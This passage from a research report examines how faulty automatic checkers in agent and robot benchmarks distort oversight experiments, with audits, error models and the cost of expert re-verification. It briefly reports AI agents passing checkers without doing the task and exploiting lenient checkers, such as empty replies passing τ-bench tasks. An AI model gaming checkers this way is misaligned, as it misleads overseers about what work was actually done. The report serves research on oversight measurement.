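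Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also studied 555 proposed tasks that the benchmark's reviewers had turned down or closed. A language model assigned each one a main reason for rejection. The average pass rates show how poorly failure identifies real difficulty:

| Main reason for rejection | Average honest pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Checker too closely fitted to one solution, or task too hard | 10 |
| Ambiguous or underspecified instruction | 17 |
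| Broken or unpredictable setup | 18 |
| Checker that agents could trick | 41 |
| Quality or descriptive information | 45 |
| Task too easy | 64 |

Ambiguous and broken tasks have similar pass rates, low enough that either could be mistaken for a very difficult task. Tasks with checkers that agents could trick have a much higher average pass rate, 41%. A checker that accepts bad work can raise the pass rate, so its task tends to look easier than it is. Selecting tasks with low pass rates therefore collects false fails but leaves out many false passes, which are more likely on tasks that look easy or moderately difficult.

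Another result counts against the idea that faults are confined to failures. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) compares an automatic auditor that could see agents' attempts with a version that saw only the tasks. On most of the benchmarks compared, the version that saw attempts gave its most severe warnings to tasks the agent had passed about as often as the other version did, or more often. This suggests that it was not simply blaming the benchmark wherever the agent had failed. These are a model's warnings and not confirmed checker errors, so they show only that an audit should cover passes as well as failures.

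### Routes and end states that nobody foresaw

Song and colleagues searched directly for unusual cases in three robot-simulation benchmarks. Developers had validated the benchmarks' checkers largely on expert demonstrations, which follow the expected route. For each of 142 tasks, a language model read the instruction and the checker's code, then proposed up to four situations in which the checker's verdict might not match the instruction. It proposed 568 situations in total and wrote programs to create them in the simulator. In 183 of these situations, the unmodified checker gave the verdict the model had predicted.

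A second model then looked at pictures of each case, without seeing the code, and rejected about two-thirds of them. After merging duplicates, Song and colleagues counted 61 distinct defects on 49 tasks. Forty produced false passes and 21 false fails. Two people confirmed all 61 and found no real defects in a random sample of 50 rejected cases.

Many of the defects arose because checkers measured a convenient proxy instead of the outcome that mattered. In RoboTwin 2.0, checkers often read the command sent to the robot's gripper instead of the position of its fingers. In one test, the robot carried a computer mouse over a stand and received a command to let go. The checker registered success while the mouse was still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand. In RoboDojo, most defects were false fails caused by checkers requiring things the instruction didn't mention. One checker rejected a figure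 8 for being upside down, although the instruction didn't specify an orientation and an upside-down 8 looks the same.

The 61 cases came from a search for defects, so they don't give an error rate. To get one, Song and colleagues repaired the checkers and scored the same episodes with the original and repaired versions. The episodes came from released policies, which are the models that control the robots. The table shows six of these policies.

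| Benchmark and policy | Original success (%) | Success after repair (%) | Passes reversed (%) | Fails reversed (%) | All verdicts changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0, LingBot-VA | 93.1 | 90.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 3.1 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, π0.5 | 46.2 | 42.3 | 10.2 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| RoboCasa365, GR00T N1.5, all training data | 41.2 | 38.8 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| RoboCasa365, GR00T N1.5, 30% of the data | 37.7 | 33.8 | 12.2 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
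| RoboDojo, Rex-M1 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| RoboDojo, VPP | 30.0 | 39.1 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 9.1 |

VPP had the largest share of changed verdicts of any policy, at 9.1%. No verdicts changed for two policies on RoboCasa365. The repaired checkers also accepted 1,233 expert episodes, so the repairs had not made the tasks harder than the instructions required.

These results support the claim about unusual episodes, since the checkers work on the expert's route and make errors elsewhere. This is partly true by construction, because RoboTwin 2.0 keeps a starting arrangement only if the scripted expert passes the check on it. There is reason to expect the same pattern in other benchmarks, because their developers also find and fix errors on the routes they try.

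The same defect can affect one policy but not another. In a bell-pressing task, one checker passed episodes in which the gripper stopped above the bell without touching it. After the repair, π0.5 lost all its successes on this task and X-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 20%, while LingBot-VA kept all its successes. The policy rankings stayed the same on all three benchmarks, although the gap between VPP and Rex-M1 shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 0.9. Stable rankings are less reassuring for an oversight experiment, which relies on the verdicts on individual episodes.

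For computer use, the closest equivalent is a review of episodes from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, needed reliable labels to test an automatic judge. They checked every episode that the scripts had passed and found no false passes. Two researchers separately reviewed the episodes that the scripts had failed. For an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which passed 55.9% of 361 tasks, one found 37 false fails, the other found 35, and they agreed on 34. Those 34 are about 21% of the agent's fails and 9% of all verdicts on the agent. Where the two disagreed, the script's verdict stood, so the count slightly favours the checkers.

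Cui and colleagues give three causes, with an example of each:

- The agent took a different route. A task asked for the Chrome browser's language to be changed to Korean. The agent did this by typing commands instead of using the browser's menus, and the script failed it.
- The script's list of acceptable answers was incomplete. The agent had to rename a photograph of Mount Hua after the mountain. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only names such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".
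- The instruction was ambiguous. It asked for a new column in a table that had columns A and B. The agent put it in column D, and the script looked only in column C.

Alternative routes and incomplete lists are both cases where developers failed to anticipate something, so this review supports the claim for false fails. It doesn't support the claim for false passes, because it found none among about 200 passes from this agent, and the true rate is probably below 2%. OSWorld's scripts often look for a specific final result, which unfinished work may rarely produce by accident. The robot checkers that gave false passes typically tested too little or accepted a loose approximation. Whether errors tend to be false passes or false fails therefore depends on how a benchmark's developers write its checkers.

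Agents also sometimes pass a checker without doing the task. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, found cases of this in its own records.

### Errors that anyone would notice

In τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, some airline tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer might ask to change a ticket that does not allow changes, and the agent should refuse. The checker passed both agents that correctly refused and agents that did nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

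An overseer reading such an episode would notice that the agent never answered the customer. The label is wrong, but the episode is neither ambiguous nor hard to judge. The 38% is the share of tasks open to this error, not an error rate for real agents, which usually reply. A real agent that looked up the ticket and refused the change would deserve to pass.

Other errors also fall on episodes that are easy to judge. Almost anyone could see that "Mount Huashan" names the right mountain, or that a robot is still holding a mouse in the air. Zhang and colleagues describe a checker for a gene-analysis task that did not penalise an agent for adding wrong genes to its list. An overseer would notice if the list contained every gene, but might well miss a few wrong ones.

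Some errors do take close attention to notice. KernelBench asks agents to write code for graphics processors. Its tests covered too few kinds of input, so it overstated the agents' success by 31 percentage points, according to the same 2025 checklist that reports the τ-bench result. An overseer reading that code would have to think of the missing inputs to catch the error. An overseer watching a video could also easily miss that a gripper stopped just above a bell.

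An episode that the checker's author did not anticipate may still be easy for the overseer to judge. For example, a person may see at once that an unexpected file name is acceptable, while a program that accepts only listed names will reject it. This weakens the argument that checkers fail exactly where oversight is most informative, but does not refute it, because nobody has counted how many wrong verdicts fall on episodes that are easy for the overseer and how many fall on hard ones.

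### The evidence that would decide the matter

A decisive audit would sample episodes at random from every level of difficulty, include both passes and fails, and measure difficulty without using the checker's verdicts. Several published audits meet some of these conditions.

Many audits examine only passes or only fails. Dong and colleagues sampled only fails. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, software maintainers reviewed agents' code only if it had passed the tests, and METR treated every fail verdict as correct. Where people look also affects which errors they find by accident, because a surprising fail gives developers a reason to investigate, while an undeserved pass may attract no attention. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* reports 28 defects in its developers' own checkers, of which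 24 caused false fails and only two caused false passes. In all but one case, the developers had first blamed the model. In one of the false passes, renaming a single output field let incorrect work pass every check.

OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro was broader. An automatic filter screened all 731 public tasks and flagged 286, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They looked for tests that were too weak as well as too strict. Weak tests were the problem the engineers named most often on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher. But the filter selected tasks using records of failed attempts, and the engineers reviewed only the tasks it flagged. The published results also do not separate hard tasks from easy ones.

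The 2024 screening of SWE-bench used a random sample and estimated difficulty separately. But the developers rated tasks rather than agents' episodes, and they could report tests that accept bad work only in a space for other comments. Cui and colleagues reviewed both passes and fails, but they broke down the false fails by type of software rather than by difficulty.

Even an audit that combined all these features would measure only how hard the tasks are for agents, while an oversight experiment also depends on how hard the episodes are for overseers to judge. Researchers could measure this by asking people without assistance to judge the same episodes. They could then compare the checker's error rate on episodes these people often misjudge with its rate on episodes they nearly always judge correctly. Researchers would have to score both the people and the checker against expert labels,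 because scoring the people against the checker would count the checker's errors as theirs. No published audit of an agent benchmark appears to have made this comparison.

Cui and colleagues' 361 episodes are a good place to start, since people have already reviewed both the passes and the fails. If most of the 34 agreed false fails resemble the Mount Hua photograph, unaided people will judge them correctly, and the checker's errors will fall mainly on episodes from which we can learn little about oversight. If most resemble the column in the wrong place, the errors will fall on the episodes where help could make a difference.

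## What do wrong verdicts do to an experiment's result?

Wrong verdicts usually make the difference between two arms look smaller than it is. They can also reverse the difference or create one where none exists. Which happens depends less on the checker's overall error rate than on how each arm's overseers judge the episodes the checker got wrong.

### When the errors are independent

Suppose an overseer judges each episode as a pass or a fail and is right with probability *a*. The checker is wrong with probability *e*, and its errors are unrelated to the overseer's. The overseer agrees with the checker when both are right or when both are wrong, because with only two possible verdicts, two wrong ones are always the same. Measured accuracy is therefore

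*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*).

A perfect overseer scores only 1 − *e*. An overseer who guesses at random scores 50% however bad the checker is. If unaided overseers have true accuracy *a*₀ and assisted ones *a*₁, the measured difference between the arms is

(1 − 2*e*)(*a*₁ − *a*₀).

A 10% error rate thus removes a fifth of the true difference, and a 30% error rate removes three-fifths.

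Suppose an experiment has 1,000 episodes, and the checker is wrong on 2% of the 800 routine ones and 30% of the 200 that are hard to judge. It then gives 76 wrong verdicts, or 7.6% overall. The 30% is an assumption. Audits suggest that errors are concentrated on some kinds of episode, but they have not measured the error rate on hard ones. Unaided and assisted overseers are each right on 95% of the routine episodes. On the hard ones, unaided overseers are right 60% of the time and assisted overseers 80%.

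| Episodes | Checker error (%) | True accuracy, unaided (%) | True accuracy, assisted (%) | Measured accuracy, unaided (%) | Measured accuracy, assisted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 routine | 2.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 93.2 | 93.2 |
| 200 hard | 30.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 62.0 |
| All 1,000 | 7.6 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

The true gain from assistance is 4.0 percentage points, but the measured gain is 1.6. If the same 76 errors were spread evenly across all episodes, the measured gain would be about 3.4 points. The uneven errors reduce the measured gain more because the whole gain comes from the hard episodes, where the shrinkage factor is only 0.4.

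An experimenter cannot correct for this with the overall error rate alone. Dividing the measured 1.6 points by 1 − 2 × 0.076 gives 1.9 points, still less than half of the true gain.

Checkers also tend to make one kind of error more than the other. Let *u* be the share of completed tasks that the checker fails, and *v* the share of uncompleted tasks that it passes. The measured improvement in recognising completed work is then the true improvement multiplied by 1 − 2*u*, and for catching uncompleted work the multiplier is 1 − 2*v*. If half of the episodes are completed tasks and assistance helps equally on both kinds, the overall multiplier is 1 − *u* − *v*. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers used in training AI models, derives the same factor for how much of the training signal remains after a checker's errors.

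In the OSWorld-Verified episodes that Cui and colleagues reviewed, the checker scripts wrongly failed 34 of the roughly 236 tasks that one agent completed (14%) and made no false passes. If overseers' errors were independent of the scripts' errors, an experiment on those episodes would understate any improvement in recognising completed work by about 29%, but would not understate an improvement in catching failures.

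A published variant of the sandwiching design illustrates the ceiling of 1 − *e*. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people judged answers to questions about stories they had not read. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had read the story, and 74% after talking to a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debaters also rated whether the answer marked as correct really was correct, and Michael and colleagues used these ratings to estimate that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%. Faulty questions could therefore account for nearly half of the debate judges' 16-point shortfall.

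The faulty questions probably had little effect on the comparison. Michael and colleagues attributed 13% of the mistakes after debates and 4% of those after consultancies to bad questions, or about three mistakes and one. Counting all four as correct would widen the gap between debate and consultancy by about one percentage point.

### How a gain can turn into a loss

Good assistance is likely to break the independence assumption, because an assistant that helps overseers recognise an unfamiliar route to the goal will help most on episodes that a narrow checker marks as failures.

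In the example, the checker is wrong on 60 of the hard episodes, and unaided overseers are right on 36 of those. Suppose that assistance makes overseers right on all 60 and changes nothing else. They are now right on 24 more episodes, so their true accuracy rises by 2.4 points, from 88.0% to 90.4%. But they used to agree with the checker on those 24 episodes and now disagree with it, so their measured accuracy falls by the same amount, from 85.4% to 83.0%.

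The general rule is simple and needs no assumption about independence. Let *G* be the number of extra correct judgements on episodes that the checker scored correctly, and *W* the number on episodes that it scored wrongly. Then

true gain = *G* + *W*, and measured gain = *G* − *W*.

When the errors were independent, assistance added 28 correct judgements on correctly scored hard episodes and 12 on wrongly scored ones. The true gain was 40 judgements in 1,000, but the measured gain was 16 because the 12 were counted as errors. A real improvement is measured as a loss whenever more than half of it comes from episodes that the checker scored wrongly.

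### Overseers who share the checker's mistakes

Assistance can also raise overseers' measured accuracy while making them worse at judging episodes. Suppose an assistant examines the same features of the final state as the checker, and persuades overseers to accept the checker's wrong verdict on all 60 hard episodes. Unaided, they would have judged 36 of these correctly, so their true accuracy falls by 3.6 points and their measured accuracy rises by 3.6. Overseers who copied the checker's verdict on every episode would score 100% but be right on 92.4%.

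Overlap does not have to be complete to matter. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two AI models accept the same false claim. If two judges have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Applied to an overseer and a checker, this means that correlation adds 2*ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*e*(1 − *e*)) to the overseer's measured accuracy. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in two models' text answers. A correlation of that size on the hard episodes changes the example as follows:

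- If assistance leaves true accuracy on hard episodes at 60% but introduces the correlation, measured accuracy on those episodes rises from 54% to 65%. The experiment shows an overall gain of 2.2 points although nothing has improved.
- If assistance raises true accuracy to 80% as before, and only the unaided overseers' errors have the correlation, the assisted arm appears 0.6 points worse. It is really 4.0 points better.
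- If both arms have the correlation, most of its effect cancels out. The measured gain is 1.2 points, close to the 1.6 under independence.

A difference in correlation between the arms is therefore more dangerous than correlation itself. It could easily arise when the checker is a language model and one arm uses a language model as its assistant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when one model's answers serve as the answer key for others. Each model overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. This overstatement was particularly strong for models from the same company. Each model also understated the accuracy of better models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

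Feedback can also teach overseers a reference's mistakes. Michael and colleagues scored judges by how much confidence they placed in the answer marked correct, and showed them that answer after each session. They acknowledge that this means judges facing a flawed question have to work out what its writer had in mind. An overseer who sees the checker's verdict after every episode could learn that the checker always fails episodes with an unusual file name, and start failing them too.

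Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an imperfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which the new test detects 80% of infections and the reference test detects only half, with no false alarms. If the two tests miss infections independently, the new test's measured detection rate is the true 80%. If their results among infected people have a correlation of 0.4, the measured rate rises to 96%, because the new test is then more likely to detect infections that the reference test detects than those the reference test misses. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* reports that every correction method it tested performed poorly when the two tests' errors were correlated, since the methods assume independence.

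In the closest observed case to an oversight experiment, *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants labelled 50 medical images with and without AI assistance. By the dataset's original labels, assistance produced a statistically strong improvement. When the researchers rescored the same work against an independent radiologist standard, accuracy was 80.8% with the AI and 78.4% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.178). Unaided participants had scored only 60.4% by the original labels, so those labels had understated their accuracy by 18 percentage points.

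If the radiologist standard is right, assistance probably moved participants towards some of the mistakes in the original labels. The AI may still have helped, but the result shows that replacing the reference labels can remove most of the evidence that it did.

### When the better arm still comes out ahead

Wrong verdicts can't reverse a large enough difference between two arms, however the errors are distributed. If a fraction *e* of the verdicts are wrong, an arm's measured accuracy is within *e* of its true accuracy, because wrong verdicts change its score only on the episodes they cover. The measured difference between two arms is therefore within 2*e* of the true difference. With 7.6% of verdicts wrong, an arm that leads by more than 15.2 percentage points really is better on those episodes, even if its overseers share all the checker's mistakes.

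Bowman and colleagues' result on MMLU passes this test. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had experts check 5,700 of the dataset's questions and estimated that 6.49% of all its questions are faulty. At that rate, faulty questions could account for at most 13 points of the 18.2-point gain from using the model. But some subjects are much worse than average, and the experts found faults in 57% of the virology questions they checked. This bound therefore rules out faulty questions as the full explanation for the gain only if the participants' questions were about as reliable as the dataset as a whole.

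Most differences between oversight methods are smaller than 2*e*, so their direction depends on how the errors are distributed. Independent errors preserve the order of the arms if the checker is right more than half the time and its error rate is the same on every episode. If the error rate varies, even independent errors can reverse the order when assistance helps on some episodes and hurts on others. Suppose assistance raises accuracy on the 200 hard episodes from 60% to 70% but lowers it on the 800 routine ones from 95% to 93%, perhaps by distracting people. The true result is a gain of 0.4 points, but the measured result is a loss of 0.7 points because the checker's errors cancel most of the gain on hard episodes and almost none of the loss on routine ones.

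Studies that corrected labels and re-ranked AI models found that some rankings changed and others stayed stable. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared 34 image-recognition models on the ImageNet dataset. Correcting the labels left the overall ranking largely unchanged. On the mislabelled images alone, however, it moved the top-ranked model to 29th and the last-ranked model to first. The models that performed best on the original labels had learned to reproduce the labels' systematic mistakes.

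Northcutt and colleagues then removed correctly labelled images at random, which raised the share of mislabelled images in the test from its initial 2.9%. Once that share reached about 9%, a smaller model overtook a larger one on the corrected labels, although the larger one still scored higher on the original labels. An experimenter who discards easy episodes to make an oversight test more informative may raise the share of wrong labels in the same way.

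Differences between closely matched agents are fragile because they can be mostly noise. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) rescored the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified using stricter tests. These tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of each agent's passes, while neighbouring agents typically differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. The new scores reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied. Removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise. Stricter tests did help to separate agents that were further apart. The number of agents statistically indistinguishable from the leader fell from 23 to five.

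Simulations of checker errors can be too reassuring. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking tasks, estimated its checker's error rates from human labels, then added random errors at those rates and recalculated the ranking 500 times. The top two models kept their places every time, and only the closely matched models in third to fifth place changed order. But the simulation treated errors as independent and used the same error rates for every model, so it could not have revealed a model that gained by sharing the checker's mistakes.

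### Why more episodes do not remove the bias

Collecting more episodes reduces random variation. In the 1,000-episode example with independent errors, suppose the two arms judge separate sets of episodes. With perfect labels, an experimenter would need about 880 episodes per arm for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With the checker's labels, the experimenter would need about 7,300 per arm, because the measured difference is much smaller.

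Even then, the estimate would settle at 1.6 points rather than 4.0. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same point about training data, where wrong labels cause a bias that a larger sample cannot reduce.

If assistance corrects overseers on all 60 wrongly scored episodes, a larger experiment is more misleading. With 1,000 episodes per arm, the measured loss of 2.4 points is about one and a half standard errors, and a careful experimenter would call it inconclusive. With 10,000 per arm, the same loss is more than four and a half standard errors, which would be strong statistical evidence that a helpful method does harm. To avoid this, the experimenter needs better labels or an estimate of the checker's errors from a re-verified sample.

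### A comparison before and after human review

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, October 2026) shows that correcting verdicts can move a real comparison in either direction. The researchers ran an agent built on GPT-5.5 on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, a reduced version of WebArena, with and without written guidance on how to do each task, and with a limit of either 15 or 25 actions. People then reviewed the episodes that the checker had failed, and changed a fail to a pass only if the evidence showed that the agent had done the task.

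| Action limit | Checker: successes without guidance | Checker: successes with guidance | After review: successes without guidance | After review: successes with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 49 | 49 | 58 | 61 |
| 25 | 43 | 51 | 57 | 63 |

With a limit of 15 actions, the checker showed no difference between the agent's results with and without guidance, but the review put the guided agent three tasks ahead. With a limit of 25, the guided agent led by eight tasks according to the checker and by six according to the review. A single error rate for all four set-ups could not have produced both changes. At the 15-action limit, the checker missed 16% of the completed tasks without guidance and 20% with it. At the 25-action limit, it missed 25% without guidance and 19% with it. The agent used the same model on the same tasks throughout, so even a modest change in how the agent worked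 may have affected how often the checker was wrong.

Neither corrected difference is statistically significant. With 15 actions, eight tasks succeeded only with guidance and five only without it, which gives p ≈ 0.58. (Gan and colleagues report 0.549, which fits the counts of seven and four among the 143 tasks that had guidance.) With 25 actions, the counts were 20 and 14, which gives p = 0.39. The review therefore doesn't establish that guidance helps, or that the checker concealed a benefit.

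Its evidence about verdicts also has two limitations. The reviewers looked only at fails, so any false passes remain in the corrected counts and could favour either set-up. The review tool also showed a task's episodes from the different set-ups on one page, so reviewers could have known which set-up they were judging.

The study compares ways of setting up an agent and has no overseers, but its episodes could easily be used in an oversight experiment. The reviewers found 47 false fails among the 660 episodes across the four set-ups. At least 7.1% of the reference labels would therefore be wrong, all by marking completed work as failed. Overseers who recognised the completed work in those 47 episodes would lose 7.1 points of measured accuracy, while overseers who failed any answer in an unexpected format would be marked correct for making many of the same mistakes as the checker.

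## Is expert re-verification more accurate, and what does it cost?

Experts catch many checker errors, but they also miss failures, disagree with one another and sometimes assess something different from what the checker tests. Based on published review times, experts would need between 460 and 3,150 hours to fully re-verify 1,000 episodes. Whether that is worth paying for depends largely on how many episodes are hard to judge.

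### Maintainers against a test suite

In March 2026 METR published a comparison of expert and checker verdicts on SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They said whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without knowing its source.

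The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the checker's pass rates (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. These two gaps imply that maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

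The size of the adjusted gap is less certain than its standard error indicates, because METR left out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human patches. That rate is based on only 47 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 15 and 29 points.

Part of this gap is checker error. The tests gave false passes to some patches that did not fix the reported problem or that broke other code. The rest of the gap arises because tests check only whether code works, while maintainers also ask whether it belongs in the project, and may reject working code that is verbose or ignores the project's conventions. The human patches show how much this matters, since all of them pass the tests and the projects had already merged them. When METR counted as mergeable any patch that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way there, the unadjusted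 gap fell by roughly a third, from 34.9 to 23.8 points.

The mix of reasons also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more patches than its predecessor that passed the tests but had functional faults. The main change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 was that patches that would have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Two agents could therefore have gaps of the same size, with one due mostly to false passes and the other mostly to poor code quality.

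If an experiment asks overseers whether a patch fixes the reported problem, merge decisions are the wrong reference labels, because an overseer who approved working but untidy code would be scored as wrong. Reviewers have to answer the same question as the overseers. METR's form recorded the reason for each rejection, so an experimenter using a similar form could count only rejections for functional faults.

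The study provides little evidence about false fails. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the checker had rejected valid work on one issue. METR did not choose these patches at random, and one in 27 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 18%. METR also told maintainers that the patches in the main study had passed automated tests, which may have made them more lenient. To avoid this, reviewers in an oversight experiment should not see the checker's verdict.

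### Experts who review tasks

Experts can review the tasks and their tests instead of the episodes. This is cheaper, because one review covers every episode of a task, but it does not show which episodes received a wrong verdict.

OpenAI's 2024 screening of SWE-bench collected about 5,100 separate reviews from developers who had first passed a test on 50 tasks labelled by OpenAI's engineers. Yet three developers had cleared each of the 82 tasks in which OpenAI's 2026 audit found material faults. The developers did not necessarily know the projects, and they judged the tests in the abstract. The 2026 reviewers started from tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed, which probably helped them find the faults.

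OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro included two reviews of the same 286 flagged tasks. In one, five engineers judged each task from the instruction, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automatic filter's analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark. In the other, AI agents inspected each task's code and ran its tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%. The engineers' choice of fault category overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases.

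OpenAI concludes that the agent-assisted review was conservative. This is plausible, but the counts alone don't show which review was right, because five people have more chances than one researcher to find real faults and also to raise doubtful objections.

The way an audit selects tasks can affect the kind of fault it finds. The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an audit in which Claude examined 100 randomly chosen tasks, and the most common problem was tests that were too lenient. In OpenAI's audit, such tests were the main problem on fewer than a tenth of the tasks, perhaps because its filter relied on failed attempts, which tend to point to tests that are too strict. The blog post also describes a task from the software project Flipt whose tests require an operator that should report whether a value is absent from a list to do the opposite. The original code contained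 the same bug, so a reviewer who trusted the reference solution would approve the wrong behaviour.

### What reviewers overlook

Human labels on whole episodes also contain errors. Rosset and colleagues rejected eight of 30 *AgentRewardBench* episodes that people, rather than a checker, had labelled as successes. The 30 were a random sample of the successes that had finished within the step limit, so the result is consistent with a true rejection rate of 14% to 44% among such episodes.

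Stricter guidelines may explain some of these rejections, but not all of them. In one episode, the agent had to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but opened one with a phone screenshot, and the original annotators apparently missed the difference. Because only one expert did the re-check, it is stronger evidence that careful people disagree than of who was right.

Rosset and colleagues also had two contracted annotators judge each of 106 web episodes. The two disagreed on 22 of them about whether the agent had succeeded. If each of those episodes has one correct verdict, one annotator was wrong each time, so at least 10% of all judgements were wrong. This minimum is comparable to the error rates that audits report for many checkers, and it excludes episodes that both annotators misjudged.

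The annotators probably made such shared mistakes. When they read an AI verifier's reasoning about the same episodes, they changed 34 judgements, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator described giving too much credit to work that looked mostly right, which is the same kind of mistake that trusting overseers make. An agent asked for a list of neighbourhood maps had found the list but never gave it to the user. Another, asked for the cheapest used Porsche that met several conditions, set the filters correctly but chose a car when a cheaper one was visible on the page.

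Adding reviewers therefore helps less than expected. If three reviewers are each wrong on 20% of episodes, their majority verdict is wrong on about 10% when their mistakes are independent, but still on 20% when they all overlook the same failures.

### Episodes with no single correct verdict

Reviewers can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes rating tasks in which several answers are correct, depending on how the rater reads the instructions. In one example of an agent's work from Rosset and colleagues, a user asks where the 2025 NeurIPS conference is taking place, and the agent names the main venue but leaves out the secondary one in Mexico City. In another, a user asks for a restaurant table through the website Resy, and the agent books it through OpenTable. A reasonable reviewer could pass or fail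 the agent in either case.

A majority vote hides this disagreement, because a two-to-one vote produces the same label as a three-to-zero vote. An overseer who chose the other defensible reading counts as wrong. This can also distort the comparison between arms. If the reviewers' guidelines favour strict readings and an AI assistant happens to encourage them too, the assisted arm gains measured accuracy without judging the agent's work any better.

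When reviewers disagree about an episode, it may be ambiguous, or one of them may have missed something. They have to compare their evidence to find out which. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, did this for 1,019 computer-use episodes. Three annotators labelled each episode separately. When the annotators disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the episode together and settled the verdict by discussion instead of a vote. They discarded episodes that still had quality problems.

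Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) discarded many more in *AgentHorizon*. Professional annotators recorded themselves carrying out 850 computer tasks, each of which should have been a success. Reviewers removed 327 (38%) from the set of successes because they had concerns they could not resolve. So reviewers often cannot confirm that people completed a task as instructed, even when those people set out to do so.

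Discarding every disagreement would remove some of the most useful episodes. Sun and colleagues built a hard set of 284 episodes, mostly ones on which annotators had disagreed, and the best AI judge's accuracy fell from 89.7% on the full collection to 69.7% on this set. A better rule is to keep the episodes that reviewers agree on after discussion and mark the rest as having no single verdict. The experimenter can then report the number of unresolved episodes, exclude them from the main accuracy figures, and check whether scoring them under either reading would change which arm performs better.

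Reviewers agree even less when they have to explain a failure. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science graduate students looked for the root cause of failures in long agent episodes. When two of them examined the same episode, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. Experts can supply more reliable reference labels for whether an agent succeeded than for where it went wrong.

### What full re-verification costs

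The cost is a simple product:

cost = episodes × reviewers per episode × hours per review × hourly rate.

Having three reviewers check each of 1,000 episodes, at half an hour per review, would take 1,500 hours. Half an hour is realistic for short episodes. Reviewers for *Counsel* (2026) took about 20 minutes per episode on τ-bench's customer service tasks and 30 minutes on data-analysis tasks, although a model had already marked possible errors for them to check.

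Other projects report total effort. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 hours on their 1,019 episodes, or about 47 minutes per episode across everyone involved. The reviews in *AgentHorizon* took 3.15 hours per recording, not counting the time to make the recording. *MAADBench* (2026) gives figures for two benchmarks in which people locate errors in agents' records. For TRAIL, one person annotated each record and four others verified it in turn, which took about 115 minutes per record in all. For Who&When, three experts spent 84.3 hours in total on 184 records.

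The table applies these times to 1,000 episodes. *MAADBench* assumes the lower hourly rate, and the higher one is an assumed rate for specialists.

| Basis for the estimate | Hours per episode, all reviewers | Hours for 1,000 episodes | Cost at $20 an hour | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 0.46 | 460 | $9,000 | $46,000 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.79 | 790 | $16,000 | $79,000 |
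| *Counsel*, τ-bench time, three reviewers | 1.00 | 1,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Illustration above | 1.50 | 1,500 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| TRAIL | 1.92 | 1,920 | $38,000 | $192,000 |
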